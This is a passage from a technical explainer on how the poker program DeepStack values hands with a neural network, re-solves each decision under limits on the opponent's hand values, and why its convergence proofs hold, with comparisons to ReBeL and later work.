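Brown and colleagues mention one argument for this assumption, that an adversary who plays repeatedly would eventually work out a program's strategy. This is a good reason for a program to act as if the opponent knows its strategy, since that is also the cautious assumption, but it is a weaker reason to think that the program knows the opponent's strategy or that a particular person has already worked out the program's.

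Someone could still use the network to estimate what a false belief is worth by entering the opponent's false belief in place of DeepStack's range, then averaging the returned hand values using the true probabilities. This is the same method as in the one-bet game, and it has the same limits. DeepStack doesn't use it and always enters ranges that it has derived from strategies.

### Grouping similar hands

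To make the function easier to learn, Moravčík and colleagues grouped strategically similar hands into 1,000 buckets. A bucket's probability is the sum of its hands' probabilities. Each player's range therefore becomes 1,000 numbers, and the two ranges plus the pot size give the network 2,001 inputs.

*Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Hopner and Loza Mencía, 2018) explains how this kind of sorting works. For a hand on the turn, a program calculates the chance of beating a random hand after each possible river card and collects the results in a histogram. A hand that will have an even chance whatever card comes has all its weight at 0.5. A hand that needs a particular suit to complete a flush may be almost unbeatable after some cards and nearly worthless after the rest. The two hands can have the same average chance, but they call for different play, and their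 histograms show the difference.

A standard algorithm called *k*-means then groups hands with similar histograms. It measures the difference between two histograms by how much weight has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other (the earth mover's distance). If three hands have histograms with all their weight at chances of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, the earth mover's distance from the first hand is 0.1 to the second and 0.5 to the third. Checking only whether the weights are in the same places would make all three hands equally different from each other.

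The network has no separate input for the public cards, which affect its inputs only by determining which bucket each hand goes into. A pair of eights goes into a strong bucket if the public cards include a third eight, and into a weaker one if they are an ace, a king, a queen and a jack.

Grouping hands into buckets loses some information. Suppose two hands in the same bucket have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 in a player's range. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the bucket's total at 0.04, so the network returns the same values. A bet that shifted the opponent's belief from one of these hands to the other would not change the estimates.

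Bucketing also loses information in the network's output, because every hand in a bucket receives the same value. In an example from Hopner and Loza Mencía, two hands in the same bucket are worth −1.0 and −1.3. The bucket's value is their average, −1.15, so even a perfect prediction of it is wrong by 0.15 for each hand. Hopner and Loza Mencía also trained a network on the separate probabilities of all 1,326 hands, with 52 more inputs for the public cards, and it predicted hand values more accurately than their bucketed networks.

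DeepStack's network uses buckets only to estimate values where the lookahead stops. At its current decision, DeepStack calculates separate action probabilities for each hand it could hold, whereas older poker programs played every hand in a bucket the same way. Before the flop, suits matter only in whether the two cards share a suit. That leaves 169 different kinds of hand, few enough that DeepStack doesn't need buckets.

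### Seven layers and a correction

The network has seven layers of 500 units each between its inputs and outputs. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. It passes on a positive total unchanged, but first multiplies a negative total by another adjustable number. A last set of weights turns the 500 numbers from the seventh layer into 2,000 values, one for each bucket and player. The network has about 3.5 million weights in all. Moravčík and colleagues chose seven layers as a compromise between accuracy, speed and memory, though a more thorough test suggested that five would have done almost as well.

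Nothing in these layers guarantees that one player's expected profit equals the other's expected loss. The network therefore ends with a correction. It averages each player's values, weighted by that player's range, and adds the two averages:

$$e = \sum_h r_1(h)\,v_1(h) + \sum_h r_2(h)\,v_2(h).$$

In a zero-sum game, $e$ should be zero. If it isn't, the correction subtracts $e/2$ from every one of both players' values. The next table gives an example with two hands for each player.

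| Player and hand | Probability | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, strong hand | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| First player, weak hand | 0.4 | −0.30 | −0.32 |
| Second player, strong hand | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Second player, weak hand | 0.5 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

Before the correction, the weighted averages are 0.12 and −0.08, which add up to 0.04. Subtracting half of this, 0.02, from every value changes the averages to 0.10 and −0.10.

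The correction makes the two lists consistent with each other but doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. If the true averages were 0.30 and −0.30, the corrected figures would still be far off. The correction also subtracts the same amount from each of a player's values, which leaves the differences between hands unchanged, so if the network overrates bluffing hands compared with strong ones, the corrected values will too. Moravčík and colleagues included the correction in the training, so the weights adjusted to produce good values after it rather than before it.

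### Random ranges

To train the network, Moravčík and colleagues needed a large number of situations, each with public cards, a pot and two ranges. They did not take the ranges from games between people. They generated them with a procedure that divides a total probability of 1 among all possible hands:

1. Rank the hands by their chance of beating a random hand, and split them into a weaker and a stronger half.
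2. Choose a random share of the probability for the weaker half, with every share equally likely, and give the rest to the stronger half.
3. Split each half in the same way, and continue until every group contains a single hand.

With four hands ranked from weakest to strongest, the first random choice might give a total probability of 0.3 to the two weaker hands and 0.7 to the two stronger ones. If the next choice splits the 0.3 into 0.1 and 0.2, and the last splits the 0.7 into 0.6 and 0.1, the resulting range is 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Other choices could put nearly all the probability on the strongest hand, or divide it between the strongest and the weakest, as in the range of a player who bets only with very good hands and bluffs.

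Giving each hand an independent random weight would be simpler, but the ranges would all be much alike. A player can hold 1,128 different hands on the turn, and with that many independent weights, the weaker half of the hands would almost always receive between 47% and 53% of the probability. Under the recursive procedure, the weaker half is as likely to receive 5% as 50%.

The ranges have to be this varied because CFR passes through many bad strategies before it reaches a good one. In its first iteration, every action is equally likely with every hand, so even an all-in bet reveals nothing about the player's cards. A few iterations later, the strategy may bluff far too much or not at all. DeepStack needs values for the ranges that all these strategies produce, and wrong values would push CFR in the wrong direction. Likewise, in the rock-paper-scissors variant, a search needs the value of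 −1 for always playing rock to identify that strategy as a mistake, even though no sensible player would use it.

The network learns values for beliefs that would be very strange in a real game, such as near certainty that a player is bluffing. Each value is calculated as if the beliefs were correct and known to both players, and as if both followed an equilibrium from then on, even when they must have played badly to produce those beliefs. The values therefore don't account for an opponent who will keep making mistakes.

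Brown and colleagues object that learning from random situations is inefficient. They compare it to learning to value Go positions by placing stones at random, since the vast majority of such positions would never matter in a game. In their view, DeepStack's approach worked only because its designers used a lot of knowledge about poker. The buckets reduced the number of inputs, expert knowledge shaped the random situations, and DeepStack needed no network near the end of the game. Their own program, ReBeL, learns from situations that arise as it plays against itself.

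Moravčík and colleagues chose the pot size for each of DeepStack's training situations from a distribution that imitates the pots in games between older poker programs. They first picked one of several intervals, each equally likely, and then a whole number within it. A pot between 200 and 400 chips was therefore as likely as one between 6,000 and 19,950.

### Calculating the training values

Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks in reverse order of play, so the turn network came before the flop network. For the turn network, they generated ten million situations and solved each one with 1,000 iterations of CFR+. The solutions distinguished every hand but, to save time, allowed only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. The work would have taken a single processor core more than 175 years, or about nine minutes per situation. They spread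 it over 6,144 cores of a research cluster in Quebec.

DeepStack's developers generated one million situations to train the flop network. The solver stopped as soon as the turn card appeared and took its values from the turn network, because solving through two more public cards and two more betting rounds would have taken far longer. Schmid calls this bootstrapping. It required half a year of total processor time, spread across 20 graphics processors, or about 16 seconds per situation. However, any errors in the turn network become part of the values that the flop network learns to reproduce.

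A third, auxiliary network estimates values at the end of the first betting round, just before the flop. No one acts between that point and the flop, so Moravčík and colleagues could compute its training values without solving. They generated ten million situations, applied the flop network to all 22,100 possible flops in each, and averaged the results. DeepStack uses the auxiliary network to speed up its early calculations, but takes the values that count towards its final strategy from the flop network.

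DeepStack has no network for the river, because from the turn onwards it calculates to the end of the game. Zarick and colleagues later built Supremus, a program that has a river network. They kept DeepStack's architecture and its method of generating random situations, but used more situations for most of the networks and 4,000 iterations for each solution.

| Network | Situations for DeepStack | Situations for Supremus |
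|---|---|---|
| River | no network | 50 million |
| Turn | 10 million | 20 million |
| Flop | 1 million | 5 million |
| Before the flop | 10 million | 10 million |

Training the network took two days on a single graphics processor, which was much less computation than preparing the examples required. The training went through all the examples about 350 times, in batches of 1,000, and changed the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. It measured errors with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that a few very bad predictions don't dominate the training. Moravčík and colleagues set some situations aside from training and kept the version of the network that did best on them.

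### Situations with more than one correct answer

Each training situation comes with one list of values per player, but other lists may be equally correct. In the one-bet game, when the bettor has the strong hand with probability 2/3, the correct values for the strong and weak hands run from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0). Near such a point, a tiny change in a range can change the hands' values greatly.

Schmid illustrates this with ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where the first player chooses in secret and the second player then responds. If the first player chooses rock slightly more than a third of the time and the other two equally often, the second player's best response is paper. Rock, paper and scissors are then worth −1, 0 and 1 to the first player. If the first player instead slightly favours paper, the best response is scissors, and the values become 1, −1 and 0. A small change in the first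 player's probabilities therefore moves the value of rock from −1 to 1, while the value of the whole game stays close to zero.

A network tends to smooth out such jumps because its outputs change gradually with its inputs. Schmid gives two reasons why this may do little harm. First, the jumps happen only at the corners of the value function, where the players' best strategies change. Second, if the ranges change only slightly, the old strategies remain close to optimal and give nearly the old values. A network that still outputs the old values just past a corner is therefore giving the values of nearly optimal play.

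Averaging different correct answers can also be harmless. Brown and colleagues note that any average of correct lists of hand values for the same situation is itself correct. In the one-bet game, the average of (1, 1) and (1.5, 0) is (1.25, 0.5), which are the correct values if the opponent calls a quarter of the time. A network trained on different correct answers may thus output values that match none of its examples but still belong to an equilibrium. Moravčík and colleagues therefore warn that comparing the network with a single solution for each situation may overstate its errors.

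## How DeepStack chooses an action without tracking the opponent's hand

The network estimates hand values for any pair of ranges, but DeepStack has no access to the opponent's real range during a game. Between its actions it keeps only two lists of numbers. One is its own range, and the other gives an upper limit on what the opponent should be able to win with each hand they might hold. Each time DeepStack has to act, it uses these lists to calculate a new strategy for the rest of the game, takes one action and discards the strategy. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving.

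### The trouble with assuming a range

Some earlier programs also recalculated their strategy late in a game, but they assumed that the opponent had followed a known strategy up to that point. They used Bayes' rule to derive the opponent's range from that strategy, then solved the rest of the game using that range.

The one-bet game shows how this can fail. Suppose DeepStack holds the middling hand, faces a bet and assumes that the bettor follows the equilibrium strategy. Every calling rate then looks optimal, including never calling. But a bettor who discovers that DeepStack never calls can bet every weak hand and win the pot each time.

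Under a slightly different assumption, DeepStack would either always fold or always call, and a bettor could profit from either. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, find the same pattern in a coin-matching game, where the correct belief makes every strategy look equally good and any other belief makes one predictable choice look best.

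*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), a paper on programs that adapt to their opponents, gives the underlying reason. An opponent can punish some mistakes only by playing differently earlier in the game, so a calculation that holds earlier play fixed cannot detect those mistakes.

### Limits in place of a range

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, replaced the assumed range with a value for each of the opponent's hands. In the one-bet game, with a 0.3 probability of the strong hand, the bettor's equilibrium values are 1.5 for the strong hand and 0 for the weak one. If DeepStack calls with probability $c$, a bet wins an average of $1 + c$ with the strong hand and $1 - 2c$ with the weak one. Keeping both hands within their limits requires

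$$1 + c \le 1.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 2c \le 0.$$

The first condition requires $c$ to be at most one half and the second requires it to be at least one half, so DeepStack must call exactly half the time, which is the equilibrium rate. It finds this rate without estimating which hand the bettor holds.

The answer is much harder to find in hold'em, with over a thousand hands and several bets still to come. Burch and colleagues turned the limits into the rules of an auxiliary game that CFR can solve. It deals DeepStack a hand from its range and the opponent a random hand. After seeing their hand, the opponent either takes the limit stored for that hand as a payment, which ends the game, or plays on from the current public state.

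If DeepStack's strategy lets a hand win more than its limit, the opponent will play on with that hand instead of taking the limit. If an early draft of the strategy folds to every bet, the opponent takes the 1.5 with the strong hand, because playing on would win only 1, but plays on with the weak hand, which wins 1 instead of 0. DeepStack then faces only weak hands, so it should start calling. If the next draft calls every time, the opponent plays on with the strong hand for 2 and takes the 0 with the weak one, so DeepStack should fold. The average of the drafts settles at calling half the time.

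This back-and-forth also produces a range for the opponent. DeepStack is willing to mix calls and folds only if two thirds of the hands that play on are strong. This happens, for example, if the opponent plays on with every strong hand and 3/14 of the weak ones, the equilibrium bluffing rate from the original game. The reconstructed range consists of hands worth playing against DeepStack's strategy, and it isn't a guess about what this particular opponent holds.

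Burch and colleagues proved that an exact solution of the auxiliary game is no more exploitable than the strategy that supplied the limits. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) calls this safe re-solving. Burch and colleagues tested it on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They computed an almost exact equilibrium, discarded the second-round strategy and reconstructed it. With more iterations of CFR, the exploitability of the safe version kept falling towards zero, while that of the version that assumed a range levelled off at about 0.080 chips per hand.

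Burch and colleagues also tried to repair a coarse strategy that a worst-case opponent could beat by 0.382 chips per hand. Safe re-solving reduced this loss to between 0.23 and 0.29, while assuming a range for the opponent left it at 0.39. However, assuming a range won about 0.004 chips per hand more against the original coarse strategy, because the assumed range was correct for that opponent. Burch and colleagues conclude that assuming a range may be worthwhile for a player with reliable information about the opponent's earlier strategy.

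The guarantee is only that the new strategy is no worse than the old one. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, give an example where a player can forfeit, which is never a good idea. If the old strategy forfeits half the time, its limits are so loose that a strategy that still forfeits can satisfy them. Solving another version of the auxiliary game gives the strategy that beats the limits by as much as possible on the hand where it improves least. Moravčík and colleagues kept the original kind because it did better in early tests. Kubíček and colleagues later showed that the other version can exclude some of the best strategies when the old strategy is poor.

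### What changes after each action

At the start of a game, the limit for each hand is the value of being dealt it, which DeepStack's developers computed in advance with the same solver. From then on, DeepStack follows three rules:

- **After its own action**, it updates its range by Bayes' rule and replaces the limits with the values that the new strategy gives the opponent's hands after that action.
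- **After a public card**, it removes the hands that contain the card from its range and replaces the limits with the values that the last calculation gave for that card.
- **After the opponent's action**, it changes neither list.

The last rule works even though a large bet looks like evidence about the bettor's hand, because DeepStack's own range depends only on what DeepStack has done. The limits also remain valid, because a hand's value before an action is the value of its best action, so no action can be worth more. In the one-bet game, the bettor's values before the bet, 1.5 and 0, were enough to find the right calling rate after it.

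Schmid explains that this lets DeepStack respond to bet sizes that its last calculation did not include. It recalculates from the actual pot, so it does not have to round the bet to a size it had already considered. The limits can still be wrong if the omitted bet would have been the opponent's best option.

The one-bet game illustrates both possibilities. Suppose DeepStack computed the limits of 1.5 and 0 assuming that the only possible bet is 1, but the opponent bets a different amount into the same pot.

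| Opponent's bet | Calling rates that keep the strong hand within 1.5 | Calling rates that keep the weak hand within 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any | at least 2/3 |
| 1 | at most 1/2 | at least 1/2 |
| 2 | at most 1/4 | at least 1/3 |

DeepStack can satisfy both limits against the small bet by calling at least two thirds of the time, but no calling rate satisfies both against the large bet. The auxiliary game then gives a calling rate of 1/3, the equilibrium rate for a bet of that size, and the strong hand wins 5/3. The limit of 1.5 was too low from the start because it left out a bet that would have won the strong hand more, so DeepStack's response to the bet was not a mistake.

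The rules also rely on features of poker. Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý (2019), in *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games*, point out that both players see every card and action that follows the deal, and that only one player acts at a time. In blind chess, a player may learn that their piece was captured without learning which enemy piece took it. Šustr and colleagues reformulated continual re-solving to work in any two-player zero-sum game.

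### One decision, step by step

When it is DeepStack's turn, it builds a lookahead, a tree of possible actions from the current public state. Before the flop and on the flop, the lookahead stops when the next public cards appear. On the turn and river it runs to the end of the game. DeepStack then solves the auxiliary game with a version of CFR. In outline:

```
Given: the public state, DeepStack's range,
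       and a limit for each opponent hand

Start with any strategies and any opponent range.
Repeat 1,000 times (2,000 on the river):
    Pass both ranges down the lookahead.
    Where it stops early, get hand values from the network.
    Where the game ends, calculate the payoffs.
    Pass the values back up to the current public state.
    Update the regrets and both players' strategies.
    For each opponent hand:
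        Compare the value of playing on with the limit.
        Adjust the probability of playing on.
    Use these probabilities as the next opponent range.
Average the strategies from the later iterations.
Draw an action for the hand DeepStack actually holds.
Update DeepStack's range and the opponent's limits.
```

As DeepStack works down the lookahead tree, each action changes only the range of the player who takes it. At the edge of the lookahead, the ranges reflect both players' draft strategies for all the actions leading there.

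The network takes these ranges and returns a value for each hand. On the way back up, DeepStack averages the acting player's values for each hand over the possible actions, weighted by how often the draft takes each action with that hand. It adds up the other player's values, because the ranges it passed down already account for how likely each action was. Regret matching then adjusts both drafts.

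The next iteration has new strategies, so it sends new ranges to the network. The two-round version of the one-bet game shows why DeepStack can't reuse the old values. Suppose DeepStack is now the bettor, has the strong hand with probability 0.3 as before, and uses a value function in place of the second round. One draft bets every strong hand but only a tenth of the weak ones. If the opponent calls, the probability that DeepStack is strong is 0.81, and the value function gives even the weak hand a profit of 2, since the opponent would fold to the second bet. CFR therefore bluffs more. If a later draft bets half the weak hands, the probability drops to 0.46 and a called bluff loses 1, so CFR bluffs less.

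DeepStack computes action probabilities for every hand it could hold, because it needs all of them to update its range. It uses its actual cards only at the end, to look up the probabilities for its own hand.

Moravčík and colleagues kept the lookahead small by allowing only a few bet sizes, set relative to the pot. The lookahead also includes folding and calling wherever the rules permit them.

| Round | Iterations (number averaged) | DeepStack's next bet | Bets in reply | Later bets | Median seconds per action |
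|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 1,000 (20) | half pot, pot, all-in | half pot, pot, twice pot, all-in | pot, all-in | 0.04 |
| Flop | 1,000 (500) | half pot, pot, all-in | pot, all-in | pot, all-in | 5.9 |
| Turn | 1,000 (500) | half pot, pot, all-in | pot, all-in | pot, all-in | 5.4 |
| River | 2,000 (1,000) | half pot, pot, twice pot, all-in | half pot, pot, twice pot, all-in | pot, all-in | 2.2 |

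These restrictions leave about ten million decision points, few enough for one consumer graphics card to handle. Across all rounds, DeepStack took a median of 2.3 seconds per action and its human opponents took 9.6, although some of them were playing several games at once. DeepStack is fastest before the flop because it saves its results and reuses them when the same betting sequence comes up again.

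The proof requires the limits to be the values that a worst-case opponent could achieve against DeepStack's strategy. DeepStack instead uses the average values its simulated opponent achieved during CFR, which are slightly lower. Moravčík and colleagues had no proof that this was sound, but in early tests on smaller games it usually made the strategy less exploitable. They suggest that each inexact calculation gives away a little value, which would raise the limits from one decision to the next, and that the lower values offset this increase.

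### A short hand

The next table follows an invented hand with DeepStack as the dealer.

| Event | Pot afterwards | DeepStack's range | Limits for the opponent's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinds of 50 and 100, then the deal | 150 | all hands equally likely | value of each hand at the deal |
| DeepStack re-solves and raises to 300 | 400 | more weight on hands that often raise | values after the raise |
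| Opponent calls | 600 | no change | no change |
| Flop: K♠ 8♥ 3♣ | 600 | loses hands with these cards | values for this flop |
| Opponent bets 250 | 850 | no change | no change |
| DeepStack re-solves and calls | 1,100 | more weight on hands that often call | values after the call |
| Turn: 2♦ | 1,100 | loses hands with this card | values for this turn |
| Opponent checks | 1,100 | no change | no change |
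| DeepStack re-solves and bets 550 | 1,650 | more weight on hands that often bet | values after the bet |
| Opponent folds | – | game over | game over |

The opponent bets 250, a little under half the pot, which an older program might have treated as a bet of 300. DeepStack builds a new lookahead with exactly 850 chips in the pot and 250 to call. If it holds the nine and eight of spades, it has a pair of eights, but it would make the same calculation with a pair of aces or with nothing.

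### Acting out a false pattern

Suppose an opponent folds to every river bet for two hundred games, hoping DeepStack will start bluffing more, and then begins to call. This trap would make sense against a player who tracks opponents' habits.

This pretence doesn't fool DeepStack because nothing in its calculation records how the opponent played in earlier games. Moravčík and colleagues describe its strategy as "static, albeit stochastic", meaning that it picks actions at random with probabilities that come from a fixed procedure. In the one-bet game, an equilibrium bettor wins the same amount on average whether the opponent folds or calls, so the pretence would cost the opponent no money but would also gain nothing. In a real game, the opponent could lose a lot of money by folding badly two hundred times.

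Within a single hand, an opponent also can't use a large bet to make DeepStack believe they are strong. The bet changes the pot and the price of calling, but DeepStack stores no probability that the opponent is strong. It would still fold to half of all bluffs in the one-bet game, but it would call often enough that bluffing gains nothing on average.

Because DeepStack ignores the opponent's habits, it also can't deliberately exploit them. If an opponent folds to every river bet, DeepStack won't bluff more often. Schmid and colleagues describe equilibrium play as "perfect defence". It can still win when opponents make mistakes that cost them chips, but it doesn't adjust to exploit those mistakes.

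DeepStack only approximates an equilibrium, and its losses to a worst-case opponent depend on the errors in its network and calculations. Its restricted bet sizes can add to those losses. An opponent who found a situation where DeepStack calls too rarely could exploit it repeatedly, because DeepStack wouldn't adjust. This differs from manipulating beliefs, because DeepStack would make the mistake anyway.

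### When DeepStack does estimate a range

DeepStack solves its largest lookahead when choosing its first action in a round, and CFR can take many iterations to work out which hands the opponent should play on with. To speed this up, DeepStack starts from an estimate of the opponent's range, taken from its last calculation in the previous round. The estimate therefore reflects how the simulated opponent played. DeepStack uses it in one of two ways.

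If the opponent has already acted in the round, DeepStack changes only how the auxiliary game deals the opponent's hand. It gives 90% weight to the estimated range and 10% to the completely random deal it would otherwise use. The opponent can still take the limit with any hand. Moravčík and colleagues call this the conservative option, and it keeps the guarantee because every possible hand still has some probability. DeepStack would have used it on the flop and the turn in the invented hand.

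If DeepStack acts first in the round, it uses a more aggressive method. With probability 0.9, the auxiliary game deals the opponent a hand from the estimated range and forces the opponent to play on. In the remaining 10% of deals, the opponent gets a random hand and can choose whether to play on. The reasoning is that the opponent can only have checked or called since the last calculation, so DeepStack's estimate already takes that action into account. This method saves more time if the estimate is good, but the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is wrong.

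The one-bet game illustrates how much the difference can matter, although DeepStack never uses the aggressive method when it faces a bet. With the conservative method, the limits of 1.5 and 0 lead DeepStack to call half the time, whatever it estimates the probability of a strong hand to be. With the aggressive method, it would call half the time only if that estimate were between about 65% and 70%. It would call every time if the estimate were lower and fold every time if it were higher, so an estimate of 75% would let every bluff succeed.

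This might let an opponent mislead DeepStack. For example, an opponent could call on the flop with very strong hands that the simulated opponent would usually raise. If DeepStack acts first on the turn, its estimate will then give those hands too little weight. Whether this is profitable depends on what the opponent gives up by not raising and how much the remaining 10% of deals correct the error. The opponent still can't influence the estimate by building a reputation over many games.

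Kubíček and colleagues have since found a way to use an estimated range without giving up the guarantee. Their version of the auxiliary game requires the opponent to play on with every hand at least a tiny fraction of the time, in proportion to the estimate. The estimate then helps choose among strategies that all respect the limits. In tests on small games, this kind of adjustment sometimes cut exploitability by more than half.

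## Proofs: when values that depend on beliefs give sound play

Moravčík and colleagues proved that continual re-solving with a depth-limited lookahead comes arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, provided that the value function is accurate enough and CFR runs for long enough. DeepStack uses this method but breaks several of the theorem's conditions, mostly to save time. The proof therefore explains why the design can work, but it doesn't show how well the finished program plays.

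### The bounds

The short form of the theorem is

$$\text{exploitability} < k_1\varepsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

$T$ is the number of CFR iterations in each calculation, and $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the error in the values that the lookahead uses where it stops. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend only on the game. Quadrupling the iterations halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so longer calculations can't make up for an inaccurate value function.

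A longer form of the theorem counts decisions. If the program solves the game once from the start and then re-solves $d$ times, its exploitability is at most

$$\frac{(d+1)\,k}{\sqrt{T}} + (2d+1)\,j\,\varepsilon,$$

where $k$ and $j$ are again constants of the game. In the invented hand in the previous section, DeepStack re-solved three times, so the bound would be $4k/\sqrt{T} + 7j\varepsilon$. Each further decision adds $k/\sqrt{T}$, because CFR stops before it reaches an exact solution. It also adds $2j\varepsilon$, because the value function's errors affect both the new lookahead and the limits that the program carried over from its last calculation.

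The theorem measures the error of the value function as

$$\min_{\sigma^*} \sum_h \left| v^{\sigma^*}(h) - \hat{v}(h) \right| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat{v}(h)$ is the estimated value of hand $h$, $v^{\sigma^*}(h)$ is its value under an equilibrium $\sigma^*$ for the rest of the game, and the minimum runs over all such equilibria. This is a strict measure in one respect, since it adds up the errors for all hands instead of averaging them. If the network's value for each of the 1,128 hands a player can hold on the turn is wrong by a hundredth of the pot, the total error is more than 11 pots.

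Taking the minimum can lower the measured error, because it compares the network's values with those of the nearest equilibrium. In the one-bet game, when the bettor is strong with probability 2/3, the correct values for the two hands run from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0). An estimate of (1.3, 0.5) is wrong by 0.8 in total compared with (1, 1), but only by 0.05 compared with (1.25, 0.5), which is also correct, and the theorem uses the 0.05. Using the nearest equilibrium does no harm because CFR gets new values in every iteration. If one list of values leads CFR to bluff too often, the bettor's range changes, and the next list lowers the estimated value of bluffing.

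### How the proof works

One of the proof's three parts deals with a single re-solve, where the limits on the opponent's hands may be wrong. If a limit is too high, DeepStack can adopt a strategy that lets that hand win more than it should. If a limit is too low, there may be no strategy that keeps every hand within its limit. Moravčík and colleagues show that the two problems together raise exploitability by at most the sum of the errors in the limits. Any error from solving the auxiliary game inexactly is added to this bound.

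Suppose that in the one-bet game DeepStack holds the middling hand and uses limits of 1.6 and 0.1 instead of the correct 1.5 and 0. The errors add up to 0.2. Any calling rate from 45% to 60% now satisfies both limits. The worst of these is 45%, which lets the bettor win 0.505 on average by betting every hand, instead of 0.45. DeepStack therefore loses at most an extra 0.055, far less than the bound of 0.2. The bound is higher because it counts each hand in full, however rarely it is dealt, and leaves out hands that now win less.

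Another part of the proof covers values supplied by a neural network. Burch and colleagues' earlier proof was about values that come from real strategies for the rest of the game, but a network can return values that no pair of strategies would produce. Moravčík and colleagues therefore assume that, beyond the lookahead, both players follow the equilibrium whose values are closest to the network's. The network's values then differ from that equilibrium's by at most $\varepsilon$ at each public state where the lookahead stops. These errors can add up, so the constant $j$ for a single lookahead is the number of such public states. On the flop, every betting sequence that ends the round leads to 49 of them, one for each possible turn card.

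The remaining part proves that keeping the old limits after the opponent acts doesn't give the opponent any advantage, because a hand's value before an action already equals the value of its best action. Moravčík and colleagues then apply the three results to one decision after another to get the longer bound.

### The shape of the value function

Let $V(r_1, r_2)$ be the first player's expected winnings when both players follow an equilibrium from a given public state with ranges $r_1$ and $r_2$. In every two-player zero-sum game, $V$ is concave in $r_1$ and convex in $r_2$.

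If the second player's strategy is fixed, each of the first player's hands has a best possible result against it, and the first player's total is the average of these results, weighted by $r_1$. Plotted against $r_1$, this total is a straight line when there are two hands and a flat surface when there are more. The second player chooses the strategy that gives the lowest total, so $V$ is the lowest of many flat surfaces, which is always concave. Swapping the players' roles gives the highest of many flat surfaces, which is always convex.

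Concavity means a player can't gain on average if someone else publicly reveals information about that player's cards. In the one-bet game, a bettor who is strong with probability 2/3 can expect to win 1. If a third person turned the bettor's card face up before the betting, the bettor would win only 2/3 on average. $V$ already includes what the bettor can gain by revealing information through bets. Convexity means a player can't lose on average if someone publicly reveals information about the opponent's cards.

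Brown and colleagues proved that the values of single hands are slopes of this function. They define a hand's value as the most a player can win with it while the opponent keeps to an equilibrium strategy. The theorem for the first player is

$$v_1(h) = V(r_1, r_2) + g \cdot e_h,$$

where $e_h$ is the direction that puts more weight on hand $h$, and $g$ is the slope of a flat surface that touches $V$ at the current range and is nowhere below it.

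The rock-paper-scissors variant in which scissors doubles the stakes shows what these slopes can predict. The first player's secret choice takes the place of a hand. When all three choices are equally likely, the position is worth −1/3, and rock, paper and scissors are worth 0, 1 and −2. Paper is worth 4/3 more than the position, so if the first player switches to paper in some share of games, the position's value should rise by 4/3 of that share.

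| Share of games switched to paper | Value predicted from the slope | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.05 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.80 |

The prediction is exact up to a share of 0.1. Beyond that, the second player's best answer changes from rock to scissors, and playing more paper makes things worse. Since $V$ is concave, the error can only go in this direction. For any other range $r_1'$,

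$$V(r_1', r_2) \le \sum_h r_1'(h)\, v_1(h).$$

When a player changes strategy, their range changes too. If they judged the new strategy by the hand values for their old range, they would never underestimate it, but could overestimate it badly. CFR avoids this problem by changing the strategy a little at a time and getting new values after each change.

### Carrying forward a random iteration

DeepStack uses an auxiliary game and its limits to guard against wrong beliefs about the opponent. Brown and colleagues found a method that needs neither the game nor the limits.

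They call it unsafe search when a program simply assumes a range for the opponent. In the same rock-paper-scissors variant, suppose the program plays second and CFR puts the first player's probabilities at 0.4001, 0.3999 and 0.2. The program's best response is always paper, so an opponent who knows this can play scissors and win two points every time.

Brown and colleagues' program picks one of its CFR iterations at random. It assumes that both players have followed the strategies from that iteration, derives both ranges by Bayes' rule, and starts its next calculation from them. The result may be a terrible strategy, such as always playing rock. That doesn't matter as long as the program arrives at "always rock" as often as the correct mixture plays rock, 40% of the time in this example, because an opponent who can't see the random choice faces that mixture.

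The program can pick one CFR iteration at random and follow it because CFR's guarantee applies to the average of its iterations, and following a random one has the same effect as playing that average. The ranges must come from the same iteration because the network valued the rest of the game for those ranges. In the one-bet game, the program would fold if it drew an iteration where the simulated bettor bluffs too little, and call if it drew one where the bettor bluffs too much. CFR balances these two kinds of iteration, so over many draws the program calls about half the time.

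Brown and colleagues proved that this method approximates an equilibrium if the value network has an error of at most $\delta$. They print the bound as $\delta C_1 + \delta C_2/\sqrt{T}$, but the second $\delta$ seems to be a misprint. With a perfect network, the printed bound would be zero even after one iteration of CFR, when the strategy is still random. A bound of the form $\delta C_1 + C_2/\sqrt{T}$ would match DeepStack's.

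The argument requires an accurate network, but it doesn't matter how the network was trained, so Brown and colleagues point out that the argument also applies to earlier programs with such networks, including DeepStack. DeepStack could then store a range for each player and drop the limits. Brown and colleagues write that the extra constraints in earlier safe methods made programs play worse in practice, and that every competitive program had used unsafe search for at least some decisions. A drawback of their own method is that the program might draw a very early iteration, when the strategy was still poor. Newer versions of CFR reduce this risk by giving early iterations little or no weight.

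Such a program takes its opponent's range from a randomly chosen moment in its play against itself, not from an estimate of what the opponent holds. It might use a quite different range the next time it plays the same person in the same situation. The play is safe because the opponent can't predict which range the program will use.

### Hands that a player never brings

DeepStack's proof compares the network's values with those of an equilibrium for the rest of the game. Kovařík and colleagues found a simple game in which CFR produces a very poor strategy when it uses equilibrium values, though they had initially thought such values would always be good enough.

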